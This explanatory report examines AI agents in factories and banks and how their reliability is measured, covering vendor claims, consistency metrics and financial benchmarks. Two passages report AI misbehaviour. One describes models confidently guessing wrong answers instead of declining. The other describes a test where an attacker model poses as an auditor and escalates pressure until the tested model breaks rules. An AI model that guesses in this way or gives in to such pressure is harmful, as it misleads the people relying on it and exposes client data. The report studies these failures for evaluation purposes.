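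In quality work, an agent looks for whatever changed when the defects began. Augury's agent compares a rise in scrap with machines, shifts, raw materials and maintenance history. The Chinese appliance maker Midea says its system, which draws on more than 12 million past cases, can trace a customer's complaint to a production line and a root cause within seconds. A fast match can still be wrong, because a rise in defects on the night shift may come from a batch of steel that arrived that evening rather than anything the crew did.

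Purchasing is the least developed of the five roles. Augury's maintenance agent can pick the right bearing and grease from a parts list, but the company says an agent that orders the part is still in the future. An agent at Midea monitors 35 points in the company's supply chain and, by Midea's own figures, cut the time to respond to a problem from 48 hours to 12 or less.

### Writing the controller's program

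In April 2026, the German engineering company Siemens launched an agent that writes programs for industrial controllers. An engineer might ask it to add a station to a conveyor. The agent reads the existing project in Siemens's engineering software, writes the code, checks it against the project's requirements and revises it until it is ready for review.

Having a language model write controller code for an engineer to review is a cautious way to use it with machinery. The model may write different code each time, but the controller keeps running the version the engineer accepted. The engineer can test that version before it moves anything. But a mistake that gets past review stays in the controller until somebody notices it, and it may appear only in a rare situation, such as a restart after a power cut.

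Siemens claims that the agent completes work two to five times faster than people do by hand, with "up to 80 percent higher solution quality". It doesn't explain how it measured quality, and "up to" means that the figure is the best result. Siemens piloted the agent with more than 100 firms in 19 countries. In a later release, it described more than 100 companies in 19 countries as "using" the agent, and these may be the same firms. One of them, Prism Systems, reported that creating and importing code now takes seconds. A buyer would also need to know how long engineers spend checking that code.

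### The other savings that vendors report

The vendors' other figures have similar problems. Jung says a single agent saves around €1 million per plant a year in early deployments, but does not show the calculation. Dassault Systèmes' figures are targets of up to 50% more efficient manufacturing engineering and up to 50% lower costs from poor quality.

Augury reports that a glass manufacturer using Augury's agents kept its plant running 92% of the time through serious material shortages. This is an actual outcome, but it is hard to credit the agents for it without knowing how the plant would have done otherwise.

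In May 2025 Siemens said that pilots of its maintenance software had cut the time spent on reactive maintenance by an average of 25%. An average is more useful than an "up to" figure. By June 2026 Siemens (2026) was advertising 85% faster resolution of production issues and a 95% reduction in manual effort among customers of a newer product. These customers are probably not typical, because a vendor has an incentive to choose the best results.

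None of these figures is an error rate. A plant manager would want to know how often the agent misidentifies the faulty part, because technicians then replace a working component and leave the real fault in place.

### Plants where an agent changes the settings

At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, AI agents control part of the process directly. The oil company Aramco and the Japanese automation firm Yokogawa installed them in the unit that uses a chemical called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. These agents use reinforcement learning rather than a language model. They learn by trial and error which actions earn the best score, as Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* explains.

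Yokogawa trained the agents on a plant simulator and evaluated them. It then connected them to the existing control system, so that the plant's own safety functions still applied, and extended their control in three phases. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. Operators also had to step in much less often.

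The two companies reported these results themselves in October 2025, while a detailed evaluation was still under way. The savings are plausible because such a system can continually make small adjustments that a busy operator can't. But they are not evidence that a language model could do the same job, because the Fadhili agents learned one process from a simulator, whereas a language model learns mainly from text and responds more slowly.

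At Midea's washing-machine factory in Jingzhou, China, a central "factory brain" coordinates 14 agents across 38 kinds of task, according to KrASIA's *Midea's “AI agent factory” signals a new model for global manufacturing*. All About Industries reports that the agents dispatch robots and give instructions to a robot that works beside people. The factory is harder to classify because public accounts don't make clear how much of this a language model decides or whether anyone approves it.

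The factory's general manager, Lv Hongzhi, said that operational efficiency had risen by more than 80% and that jobs which once took hours now took a few minutes, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification*. KrASIA reports that they take seconds. The World Record Certification Agency issued the certificate after what Metrology News describes as on-site verification and technical audits. The certificate recognises the factory as the first of its kind, which is little evidence of how often its agents make mistakes.

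In January 2026, Siemens and the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans for "fully AI-driven" factories, starting that year with a Siemens electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany.

At least one supplier is more cautious. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, which covers the software vendor HighByte's approach, recommends that operators review each change the AI proposes. A fully autonomous mode exists, but the article advises most manufacturers against using it in production and predicts that AI will remain an assistant for at least a couple of years. This advice is more credible because it comes from the sellers' side of the market.

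### How much is in production

Most published research is at an earlier stage than the vendors' announcements suggest. In their May 2026 review, Henkel and colleagues classed eight of 88 publications as close to deployment. Those eight may not all describe agents in daily use, because a prototype tested in working conditions is enough to qualify for the category.

Only 19 of the publications were about production and manufacturing control. The largest group, with 34, covered areas such as power grids, cloud computing and building management, which is where CodeReAct would probably belong.

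The agents' purposes also differ from those that vendors emphasise. Assisting a user was a purpose in 71 of the 88 publications, and diagnosing faults in 24. Only 11 involved scheduling, about which Bosch and Dassault Systèmes make large promises. Scheduling made up 4.8% of all the purposes recorded in the new review, down from 15.3% in the earlier review of rule-based agents. Henkel and colleagues suggest that unreliable output from language models may be one reason for the drop.

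The researchers ran their search in September 2025, so the review doesn't cover more than a year of rapid progress, including the CodeReAct deployment paper and Siemens's programming agent. Better models have probably reduced some of the problems it lists, such as code that doesn't run.

They may have done less about the most frequently reported limitation, that developers had tested their agents only in simulation, on narrow tasks or at a single site. CodeReAct had this problem too. Its data centre is one of 32 sites in a portfolio, and Zhou and colleagues found that equipment layouts differed so much between sites that each needed its own configuration.

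## How an agent's reliability is measured

The few accuracy figures that banks and industrial firms have released are averages, such as the 99% credited to JPMorgan's cheque software or the 72% of queries that CodeReAct completed. An average doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones each day, which matters a lot to the people who check its work.

### Two agents that both average 80%

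Suppose two agents each repair 80% of faulty payments correctly. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 80% and always fails on the rest, perhaps because it can't read one country's address format. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any payment. Both would score about 80% on a single test run.

Repeated attempts distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one with the same average success rate. For a single task, pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds on all k. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. A steady agent that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks scores 0.80 on both measures, however many attempts it gets. An erratic agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task has a pass^8 of 0.8^8, or about 0.17, and a pass@8 of almost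 1.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@8 | 0.80 | Over 0.9999 |
| pass^8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The erratic agent's figures are based on independent attempts, where a failure on one doesn't change the odds on the next. Real agents often repeat their mistakes, so most fall between the two.

A high pass@k is useful when each attempt can be checked easily, as when a programmer's tests reject bad code and the agent tries again, but much less useful when a payment has already gone out. A steady agent, which fails on the same payments each time, is usually easier to manage because the firm can send those payments to a person once it has identified them. But retries won't help, and the same customers will suffer every time until somebody notices.

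The last row of the table shows outcome consistency, a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that the agent always passes or always fails counts as 1, and a task that it passes half the time counts as 0. The erratic agent has p = 0.8 on every task, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36. With few attempts per task, the score tends to be too high, because the agent will pass some tasks every time by luck. With five attempts per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average.

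An agent that fails every task also scores a perfect 1.00 for outcome consistency, so the measure is only informative alongside accuracy. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests agents on satellite images, ran 12 models three times on 226 questions. Qwen 3.7 Flash was right only 31% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 62%, yet the published counts give Qwen the higher outcome consistency, 0.79 against 0.67. Qwen's score includes 129 questions that it got wrong on all three runs.

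In the same counts, GPT-6 Astra gave 549 right answers out of 678 and DeepSeek Flash gave 547, so both averaged 81%. Astra was right all three times on 77% of the questions and DeepSeek Flash on 68%. A purely erratic agent with the same average would have been right all three times on about 53%, so both models were closer to the steady agent.

### Errors over many steps

A virtual colleague's task may take dozens of tool calls. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete the 20-step task correctly 99% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

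This arithmetic assumes that the steps fail independently, that they all have the same error rate and that any mistake spoils the result. None of these assumptions holds for agents. Many agents can read an error message and try something else, which raises the real figure above 82%. The figure also rises if mistakes are concentrated in a few difficult tasks, because more of the other tasks are then completed without error. But the error rate may climb late in a long task, for example after the harness has shortened the history and dropped a detail that the agent needed.

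Measuring whole tasks is safer than multiplying the scores of single steps. Evidence on very long tasks is limited. Rabanser and colleagues gave their agents at most ten minutes for each task, and they list how errors build up over hours or days as an open question.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a bank wants to claim that its agent misdirects fewer than one payment in 10,000. An agent with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n payments. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the bank needs enough error-free payments that this chance is at most 5% when p is one in 10,000. That takes about 3/p payments, or roughly 30,000. In general, n error-free payments support a claim that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the bank finds one error, it needs about 47,000 payments in total.

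The rule only works if the trials are independent, come from the same mix of cases as the real work, and all use the same deployment, and if someone notices every error. If the bank runs 300 payments a hundred times each, it gets 30,000 runs but has still tested the agent on only 300 payments. If the bank replaces the model, the old trials are weak evidence of the new model's reliability.

A large bank could collect 30,000 payments quickly, but checking them all against the right answers would be expensive. A maintenance agent that drafts ten work orders a day would take more than eight years to produce 30,000. An error rate of one in 10,000 may still be too high, since at BNY's volume of 500,000 cheque images a day it would mean 50 errors daily.

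### Twelve metrics in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton looked at how engineers in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling think about reliability. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics for AI agents. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Compares success and failure over repeated runs of the same task |
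| Consistency | Mix of actions | Compares how often the agent takes each type of action from run to run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Counts the edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | Measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Divides accuracy when tools fail by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Divides accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change by normal accuracy |
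| Robustness | Prompts | Divides accuracy on reworded instructions by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Compares stated confidence with how often the agent is right |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Checks whether successes carry higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Penalises the squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Gives the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
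| Safety | Harm severity | Grades the worst violation in each task that had one |

To measure calibration, the researchers group an agent's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

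An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task, and gets 70% of them right, is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence is useless for deciding which cases a person should see, because it is the same for every case. The agent would still get a Brier score of 0.79, which looks respectable on a scale where 1 is perfect. T3 agents, which hand a case over when they are uncertain, depend on discrimination, the ability to report higher confidence on tasks they get right than on tasks they get wrong.

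The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average score. They report safety separately and recommend treating it as a hard constraint.

### How the Princeton team tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require an agent to search the web, read files or run code, and an answer counts only if it matches the official one. The team used 165 of these questions. τ-bench is closer to a virtual colleague's job. The agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds under the airline's rules. It passes only if the airline's database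 ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the provider allowed it. Results still varied, probably in part because the rounding of numbers inside a model can depend on how busy the provider's servers are.

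The agents then faced three kinds of disturbance. In the first, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each task's instructions five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In the second, the team renamed data fields and changed the formats of dates and times. In the third, faults such as timeouts and server errors affected 20% of the calls to tools and other services.

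The fault test was probably milder than it sounds. According to the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retried a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. That would leave only about 2% of calls failing permanently.

To measure confidence, the team asked each agent to rate its own answer from 0 to 100 after finishing. GPT-4o read the transcripts and judged which rules an agent had broken and how badly.

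### What improved and what didn't

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Compliance also improved, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules than the older ones. Most violations were low or moderate in severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models, which is a concern for any firm that wants an agent to handle money. The sample is also small, so even an agent with no violations on the 26 airline tasks would show only that its violation rate was probably below about 11%.

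Although calibration has improved, an agent's confidence is not yet a reliable guide to when it needs help. On τ-bench every model was still severely overconfident, and only newer Claude models had improved, though modestly. If the airline had let each agent keep the cases it was most confident about and sent the rest to staff, with most models it would have done about as well by choosing cases at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were somewhat better. On GAIA most models had a modest ability to pick out their own successes, but that ability had stopped improving overall and had worsened in some of the most recent models.

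Consistency barely improved. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more. Another possible reason is that weak models fail the same hard tasks every time, as Qwen did with the satellite questions, and this counts as consistency. The flat trend in outcome consistency is therefore less worrying than it looks. A model that used to fail nearly everything and now passes 60% of tasks may be less consistent but much more useful. The trend in pass^k would be a better guide, because repeated failure does not raise pass^k.

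Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, though the tests covered only a few of the changes that happen in real systems. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble: most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several had large drops on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the airline's short list of tools limits how far an agent can go wrong after a misreading. On the open web, one misread word can lead it to run a different search. If that is right, a firm can make an agent more robust by giving it fewer ways to act.

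When the researchers removed the flawed airline tasks, accuracy rose and calibration improved, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A firm that writes its own test could easily make errors in the answer key too.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tested only one harness on each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made errors. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The study also excludes deliberate attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in an invoice.

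The scores are also not failure rates in the engineering sense. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure and a known mix of demands on the system. Rabanser and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents have neither. A narrow deployment such as BNY's payment repair comes closer to having both, because the bank knows which payments arrive and what a correct country code is.

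### Whether better models make these measures unnecessary

Until agents are perfect, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A firm can find and guard against failures that always occur on the same tasks much more easily than failures that change from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be reliable, because one that always succeeds is also consistent. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

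High accuracy does limit how inconsistent an agent can be. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.00, but at 98% it can't be lower than 0.92. The six best models on the satellite questions also look fairly consistent, with mixed results on only 11 to 28 of the 226 questions, compared with 100 for GPT-6 Luna. These models are newer than any in the Princeton study, but the tasks differ too much to establish that consistency has improved.

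Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested the sceptic's argument more strictly by asking current models very easy questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 prompts, in families of four closely related questions, and tried them on 18 models. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But on average they were consistently right, across repeated tries and all four questions in a family, for only 85.8% of families.

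GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five models could solve every family at least some of the time, but not consistently. The gap between what a model could do at its best and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model.

These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also tested single questions without tools, so the results describe the models and not complete agents. Still, the exam shows that a score of 97% on easy work can hide considerable inconsistency.

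Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. An agent that reads typed payment instructions might therefore make fewer such errors than one that reads scanned cheques or photographs of gauges.

Consistent success is less common on harder office work. AA-AnalystAgent tests how well models work out figures from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^5 score was 62.5%, meaning it answered that share of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It is encouraging that a developer now advertises a pass^5 score.

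### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Many tests give zero marks for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", which rewards a model for guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis penalises wrong answers in its AA-Omniscience test. The current version asks each model 3,000 factual questions, once each, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

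A model can get many facts right and still guess often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in November 2025 the rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 88%, even though that model had the best net score of the 40 tested. The net score counts wrong answers against right ones, and Gemini 3 Pro did well mainly because it got more facts right. Only four models scored above zero, so the other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

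Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate parts of its overall index. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 on how many facts it got right, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but that ranking doesn't measure how often either model guesses. A firm that chose its model by accuracy alone could end up with one that guesses most of the time when it doesn't know the answer.

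The rate is the share of questions a model doesn't know that it answers wrongly instead of declining, so it differs from the share of all responses that are wrong. If a model knew 60% of the answers and guessed wrongly on 88% of the rest, about 35% of its responses would be wrong. A model that knew only 50% but guessed wrongly on 10% of the rest would be wrong 5% of the time and would decline to answer 45% of the questions. A bank might well prefer the second model for checking clients' identities, provided it had enough staff to handle the cases the model declined.

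AA-Omniscience measures how a model answers from memory, but a deployed agent can usually look things up, so a high rate doesn't predict how often a bank's agent will be wrong. A high rate is most worrying when the records don't contain the answer. If a payment is addressed to "York" and nothing else in the file indicates the country, BNY's agent should pass it to a person, but a model prone to guessing may fill in a country code instead.

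## What tests on financial tasks have found

Agents that can look things up are now good at finding and summarising financial information, but they still get many long calculations wrong. The most detailed public results come from Vals AI, a company that tests language models on professional work.

### Questions for a junior analyst

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) tests AI agents on the work of a junior analyst at an investment bank. Version 2, released in May 2026, has 927 expert-reviewed questions about public companies. Vals AI has published 27, offers licences for 450 and keeps the other 450 secret. It calculates scores from the secret questions so that developers can't train on the test questions. Developers could still train on the licensed questions, which have the same mix of topics and difficulty.

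The agent has six tools, which let it search American companies' regulatory filings, search the web, download a page, query what it has downloaded, do arithmetic and look up share prices. It has two hours for each question and scores zero if it runs out of time. Vals AI runs every model three times and averages the results.

Each question has a list of weighted checks, such as whether a ratio is right. Some are "dealbreakers", and an answer that fails one scores zero. Any other answer scores the weighted share of checks it passes. Vals AI also reports an "all-pass" score, the share of answers that pass every check. This differs from pass^k, which requires success on every attempt.

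### How a fluent answer can fail

One test question is whether the American health insurer Centene had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025 and, if not, in which year it came closer. US insurers owe rebates when they spend less than a minimum share of their premiums on medical care, which is 80% for some kinds of plan and 85% for others.

The agent has to find Centene's medical costs and divide them by its premium revenue. For 2020 that is $86,264 million divided by $100,055 million, or 86.2%. For 2025 it is $157,702 million divided by $171,556 million, or 91.9%. Both ratios are above 85%, and the 2020 ratio is closer to the limit. Vals AI's published sample answer reaches these results and passes every check.

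An agent could easily have picked the wrong revenue figure. Centene also reports a larger total, $103,800 million in 2020, which includes revenue from services. Dividing by that total gives 83.1%, so an agent could wrongly conclude that Centene had fallen short of the 85% minimum. Its answer could be just as fluent, with correct arithmetic and a reference to a real filing, but would score zero if the 2020 ratio is a dealbreaker.

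Even the correct answer is less simple than the question implies, because the rebate rules apply to individual plans in individual states. A company-wide ratio can't be used to tell whether Centene owed anything. The agent noted that Centene had recorded liabilities of $238 million at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025 under the minimum-spending rule. A reader who took only the "no" from the answer would miss them. Vals AI wants every question to have a single unambiguous answer, which is hard to achieve even when experts write the questions.

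### Scores on Finance Agent

Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 65.4% in the final table for version 2, dated 29 October 2026. The best score in June was 57.9%, by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Vals AI gives two figures for the best all-pass score, 50.88% and 55.79%, and the lower one is probably out of date. By either figure, the best agent gave a flawless answer only about half the time.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. This table shows the best score that any model achieved in each category.

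| Category | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | 84.8% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| General questions about a company's filings | 83.4% | Muse Spark 1.3 Max |
| General calculations from reported figures | 81.8% | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Market analysis | 79.7% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Disclosure analysis | 74.5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Adjustments | 60.5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Comparables (valuing a company against similar ones) | 52.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
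| Precedents (prices paid in past takeovers) | 49.8% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Financial modelling | 34.5% | Muse Spark 1.2 |

Scores fall as an agent has to reconcile more documents and carry more figures from one step to the next. In financial modelling, one wrong input can make every later result that depends on it wrong.

Vals AI compared two agents on a question that required a discounted cash flow model, which estimates a company's value from the cash it is expected to generate. Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 rounds and passed most of the checks. GPT 5.4 Nano took 34 rounds because it did its calculations one at a time, and it failed most of the checks. Its figures were nearly right, but not close enough to earn credit. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows why a reviewer can't rely on an answer looking plausible.

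Small differences in score between models mean little, because with 450 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of roughly two percentage points. The models ranked second to fifteenth were within 3.6 points of one another. Their prices differed much more. Gemini 4 Argon cost $4.38 a question, while GLM 5.3 Flash, in fifteenth place, scored 57.9% for 10 cents a question. A bank might reasonably choose the cheaper model for simple lookups if the errors are easy to catch.

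Scores from different versions of the test are not comparable. Claude Opus 4.7 led the previous version in May 2026 with 64.4%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), but scored 51.5% on version 2. Its score fell because Vals AI had made the questions harder and allowed less rounding.

Version 2.1 has since replaced version 2. In Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), updated on 25 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.5% on the new version, the highest of the index's top 15 models. Gemini 4 Argon scores 67.7%, about two points more than on version 2, so part of the leader's improvement since October probably comes from the change of test.

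### Sound formulas and wrong numbers

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) also tests financial modelling. Agents build complete workbooks of the kind that investment banks and private equity firms use. Financial experts wrote its 103 tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least five hours from scratch. Vals AI bases the scores on 51 secret tasks.

An agent does every task twice, once by filling in an empty template and once by building a workbook from scratch. Vals AI compares the completed template cell by cell with an expert's finished workbook. A language model checks the numbers, formulas and presentation of the workbook built from scratch.

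Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score in October 2026, 76.7%. On workbooks it built from scratch, it scored 89% for formulas but only 64% for numbers. Claude Opus 4.8, which led in July, scored 87% and 61%. The gap between formulas and numbers hardly changed, although the top overall score rose by about seven points. Most of that rise came from filling in templates, where the leader's score rose from 71.1% to 80.8%.

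A formula check only shows whether a cell refers to the right inputs. In Vals AI's sample task, the agent analyses a software company's customers for a private equity firm. One figure is the churn rate, the share of recurring revenue lost because customers left. Under the instructions, a customer counts as having left only if they stop buying altogether.

Suppose the company starts the year with $100 million of recurring revenue. One customer leaves, which costs $5 million, and another drops one of its two products, which costs $4 million. The churn rate is 5%. An agent that counts the dropped product as a lost customer would report 9%. It would correctly divide lost revenue by opening revenue, so the formula would pass the formula check. A manager who clicked on the cell would see nothing wrong and would have to check the customer records to find the mistake.

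Such errors do the most damage in long chains of calculation. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% on both discounted cash flow models and models of leveraged buyouts, which are takeovers paid for largely with borrowed money. It scored 87% on summaries of a company's data, where a mistake usually doesn't affect other figures.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, has the highest score for numbers in the breakdown, 69%, but it scored only 53.5% overall on workbooks built from scratch. The breakdown can mislead here because it may leave out tasks for which the model delivered no usable workbook.

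By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 77.4% on an updated version of the test, which uses a newer model as the judge. Vals AI warns that high scores on the original test represent substantial but incomplete work that isn't ready for a client.

### Assistant work in wealth management

Milsom (2025) tested agents on the work of a wealth adviser's assistant in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh. The requests are less clear than an analyst's question, and the assistant also has to find the right file, save the result where the adviser expects it and tell the right person.

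Milsom built a simulated office with a client database, a document store, a ticketing system and a chat service, where the agent could message colleagues played by language models. The 12 tasks included calculating a client's net worth, reconciling the weights of a portfolio and preparing year-end summaries. Ordinary programs graded the work, checking, for example, that a file was in the right place with the right columns, that its numbers matched a fresh calculation and that the agent had sent the required message. Harmless differences in number formats did not count as errors, but a task counted as complete only if it passed every check.

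The agents had less trouble with arithmetic than with finding files, saving them where instructed and delivering the results. An agent might calculate a client's net worth correctly but save the file in the wrong folder, so the adviser would go into the meeting without it.

Every task had two versions, one with a short "high-autonomy" brief and one with a "low-autonomy" brief that specified details such as the file's location and format. Agents generally passed more checks and completed more tasks with the detailed brief, while cost and the number of steps changed only modestly. Autonomy here means how much the instructions leave open. It is unrelated to the tiers T0 to T4, which depend on who approves the agent's actions.

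This was a small study with tidy, invented data, and Milsom relied mainly on a single agent set-up. It also predates the models that lead Vals AI's tables. Milsom built on an earlier test of general office work, in which the best agent used Claude 3.5 and completed 24% of the tasks. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, most recently with Claude Fable 5.2. Current agents would probably lose fewer files, but a precise brief takes little effort to write and is likely to help them too.

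### From single tasks to whole workflows

In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2026), Jinru Ding, Chao Ding and colleagues also found that agents have more difficulty with whole workflows than with their parts. Their test, CNFinBench, draws largely on Chinese laws, company reports and financial records. It has 29 subtasks, such as assessing a home loan, writing a database query, calling outside software and spotting a fraudulent payment. They tested 22 models and used language models as judges. Scores were 15.4 points (presumably percentage points) lower on full chains of steps than on single steps.

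The test excludes questions that were easy for three older models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. Current models from the same developers include GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 4 Max, so many of the remaining questions may be easy by now. Most of the test consists of 11,947 single questions, which are better at measuring whether a model can write the right command than whether an agent can finish a job.

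The other part of CNFinBench is 321 four-round conversations in which a second language model tries to get the model being tested to break the rules. The attacker opens with a plausible scenario, for example by posing as an internal auditor who needs access to client data. It then uses each reply to choose a tactic for its next message, such as claiming urgency, appealing to authority or asking for a technical detail.

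Violations rose by an average of 159% in the second round. They nearly quadrupled in attacks that tried to abuse a privilege or a business process. These are relative increases, so they don't show how common violations were in the first round. But they do mean that a bank could greatly overestimate how reliably an agent refuses improper requests if it made only one such request and recorded the refusal.

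### Advice that suits the client

Milsom chose assistants' tasks because they have answers that a program can check. Suitability is harder to grade, because two competent advisers may recommend different but reasonable portfolios to the same retired couple. A recommendation can also be unsuitable even though every figure in it is correct, for example if it ties up money the couple will need next year for medical bills.

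A good controlled study would give the same client files to agents and human advisers, then have qualified reviewers grade the recommendations without knowing who wrote them. It would also measure how often reviewers disagreed about the human advisers' work, since nobody could expect them to agree more about an agent's. It would need clients who leave out important information, because part of an adviser's job is to ask for it.

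Neither Vals AI's tests nor Milsom's measure any of this, so high scores on them are weak evidence about assistants that talk to clients directly, such as those Morgan Stanley was planning to test.

### When the grader is a language model

Vals AI grades Finance Agent with a jury of three language models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have models in the ranking. Using models from rival companies should limit favouritism, but all three may still make the same mistakes.

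*Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined how often grading goes wrong. The researchers, who work for a Chinese financial data company, gave 62 tasks to each of three agents (Codex, DSH and OpenClaw), which produced 186 pieces of work. Programs checked whatever had a definite answer, and two language models independently graded the rest.

In 48.4% of cases, the grade was incomplete or the score didn't match the reasons or evidence given for it. In 18.8%, the reference material was faulty, for example because it came from the wrong reporting period, and in 15.1% the record of the agent's work was incomplete or inconsistent. Some cases had several of these problems. The researchers resolved all the problems before accepting the scores.

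Nearly half of the assessments that both model judges had graded (236 of 484) also went to a human for further examination. Only 35 of those 236 came with a proposed correction, so the share referred is not an error rate.

The experts' adjustments had little effect on the averages. Codex stayed first with about 83 points out of 100. DSH fell from 79.3 to 77.8 and OpenClaw from 77.5 to 77.0, narrowing the gap between them by one point. The earlier scores may already have included some repairs, so grading with no checks could be less accurate than this comparison suggests.

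On this evidence, model judges can probably tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not two agents whose scores differ by a point. They are less suitable for deciding whether a single report is good enough to send to a client, because their errors can average out over many reports but not on one.

### Checking how an agent reached its result

A grader who sees only the finished work can miss mistakes in how the agent produced it. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *BigFinanceBench* that financial research is useful for a decision only if another analyst can audit the sources, definitions, assumptions and calculations behind it. They built a test of 928 research tasks around that idea.

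An error-free run and high returns on past prices don't show that an agent's trading program is correct. Suppose a fund manager asks an agent for a program that buys a share at the start of the day if its price has risen above its recent average. The agent writes the program and runs it on ten years of past prices, and the returns look excellent. But the program uses each day's closing price to decide whether to buy that same morning, which no real trader could do.

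*Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents QuantHarness, a harness designed to catch such mistakes. Before writing any code, the agent has to record how it understood the request, including its assumptions. It then turns the request into exact trading rules, matches each rule to existing data and plans the calculation. The harness checks the finished program and tests it on past prices. After a review, it accepts the strategy, returns it to an earlier stage for correction or ends the run without accepting a strategy.

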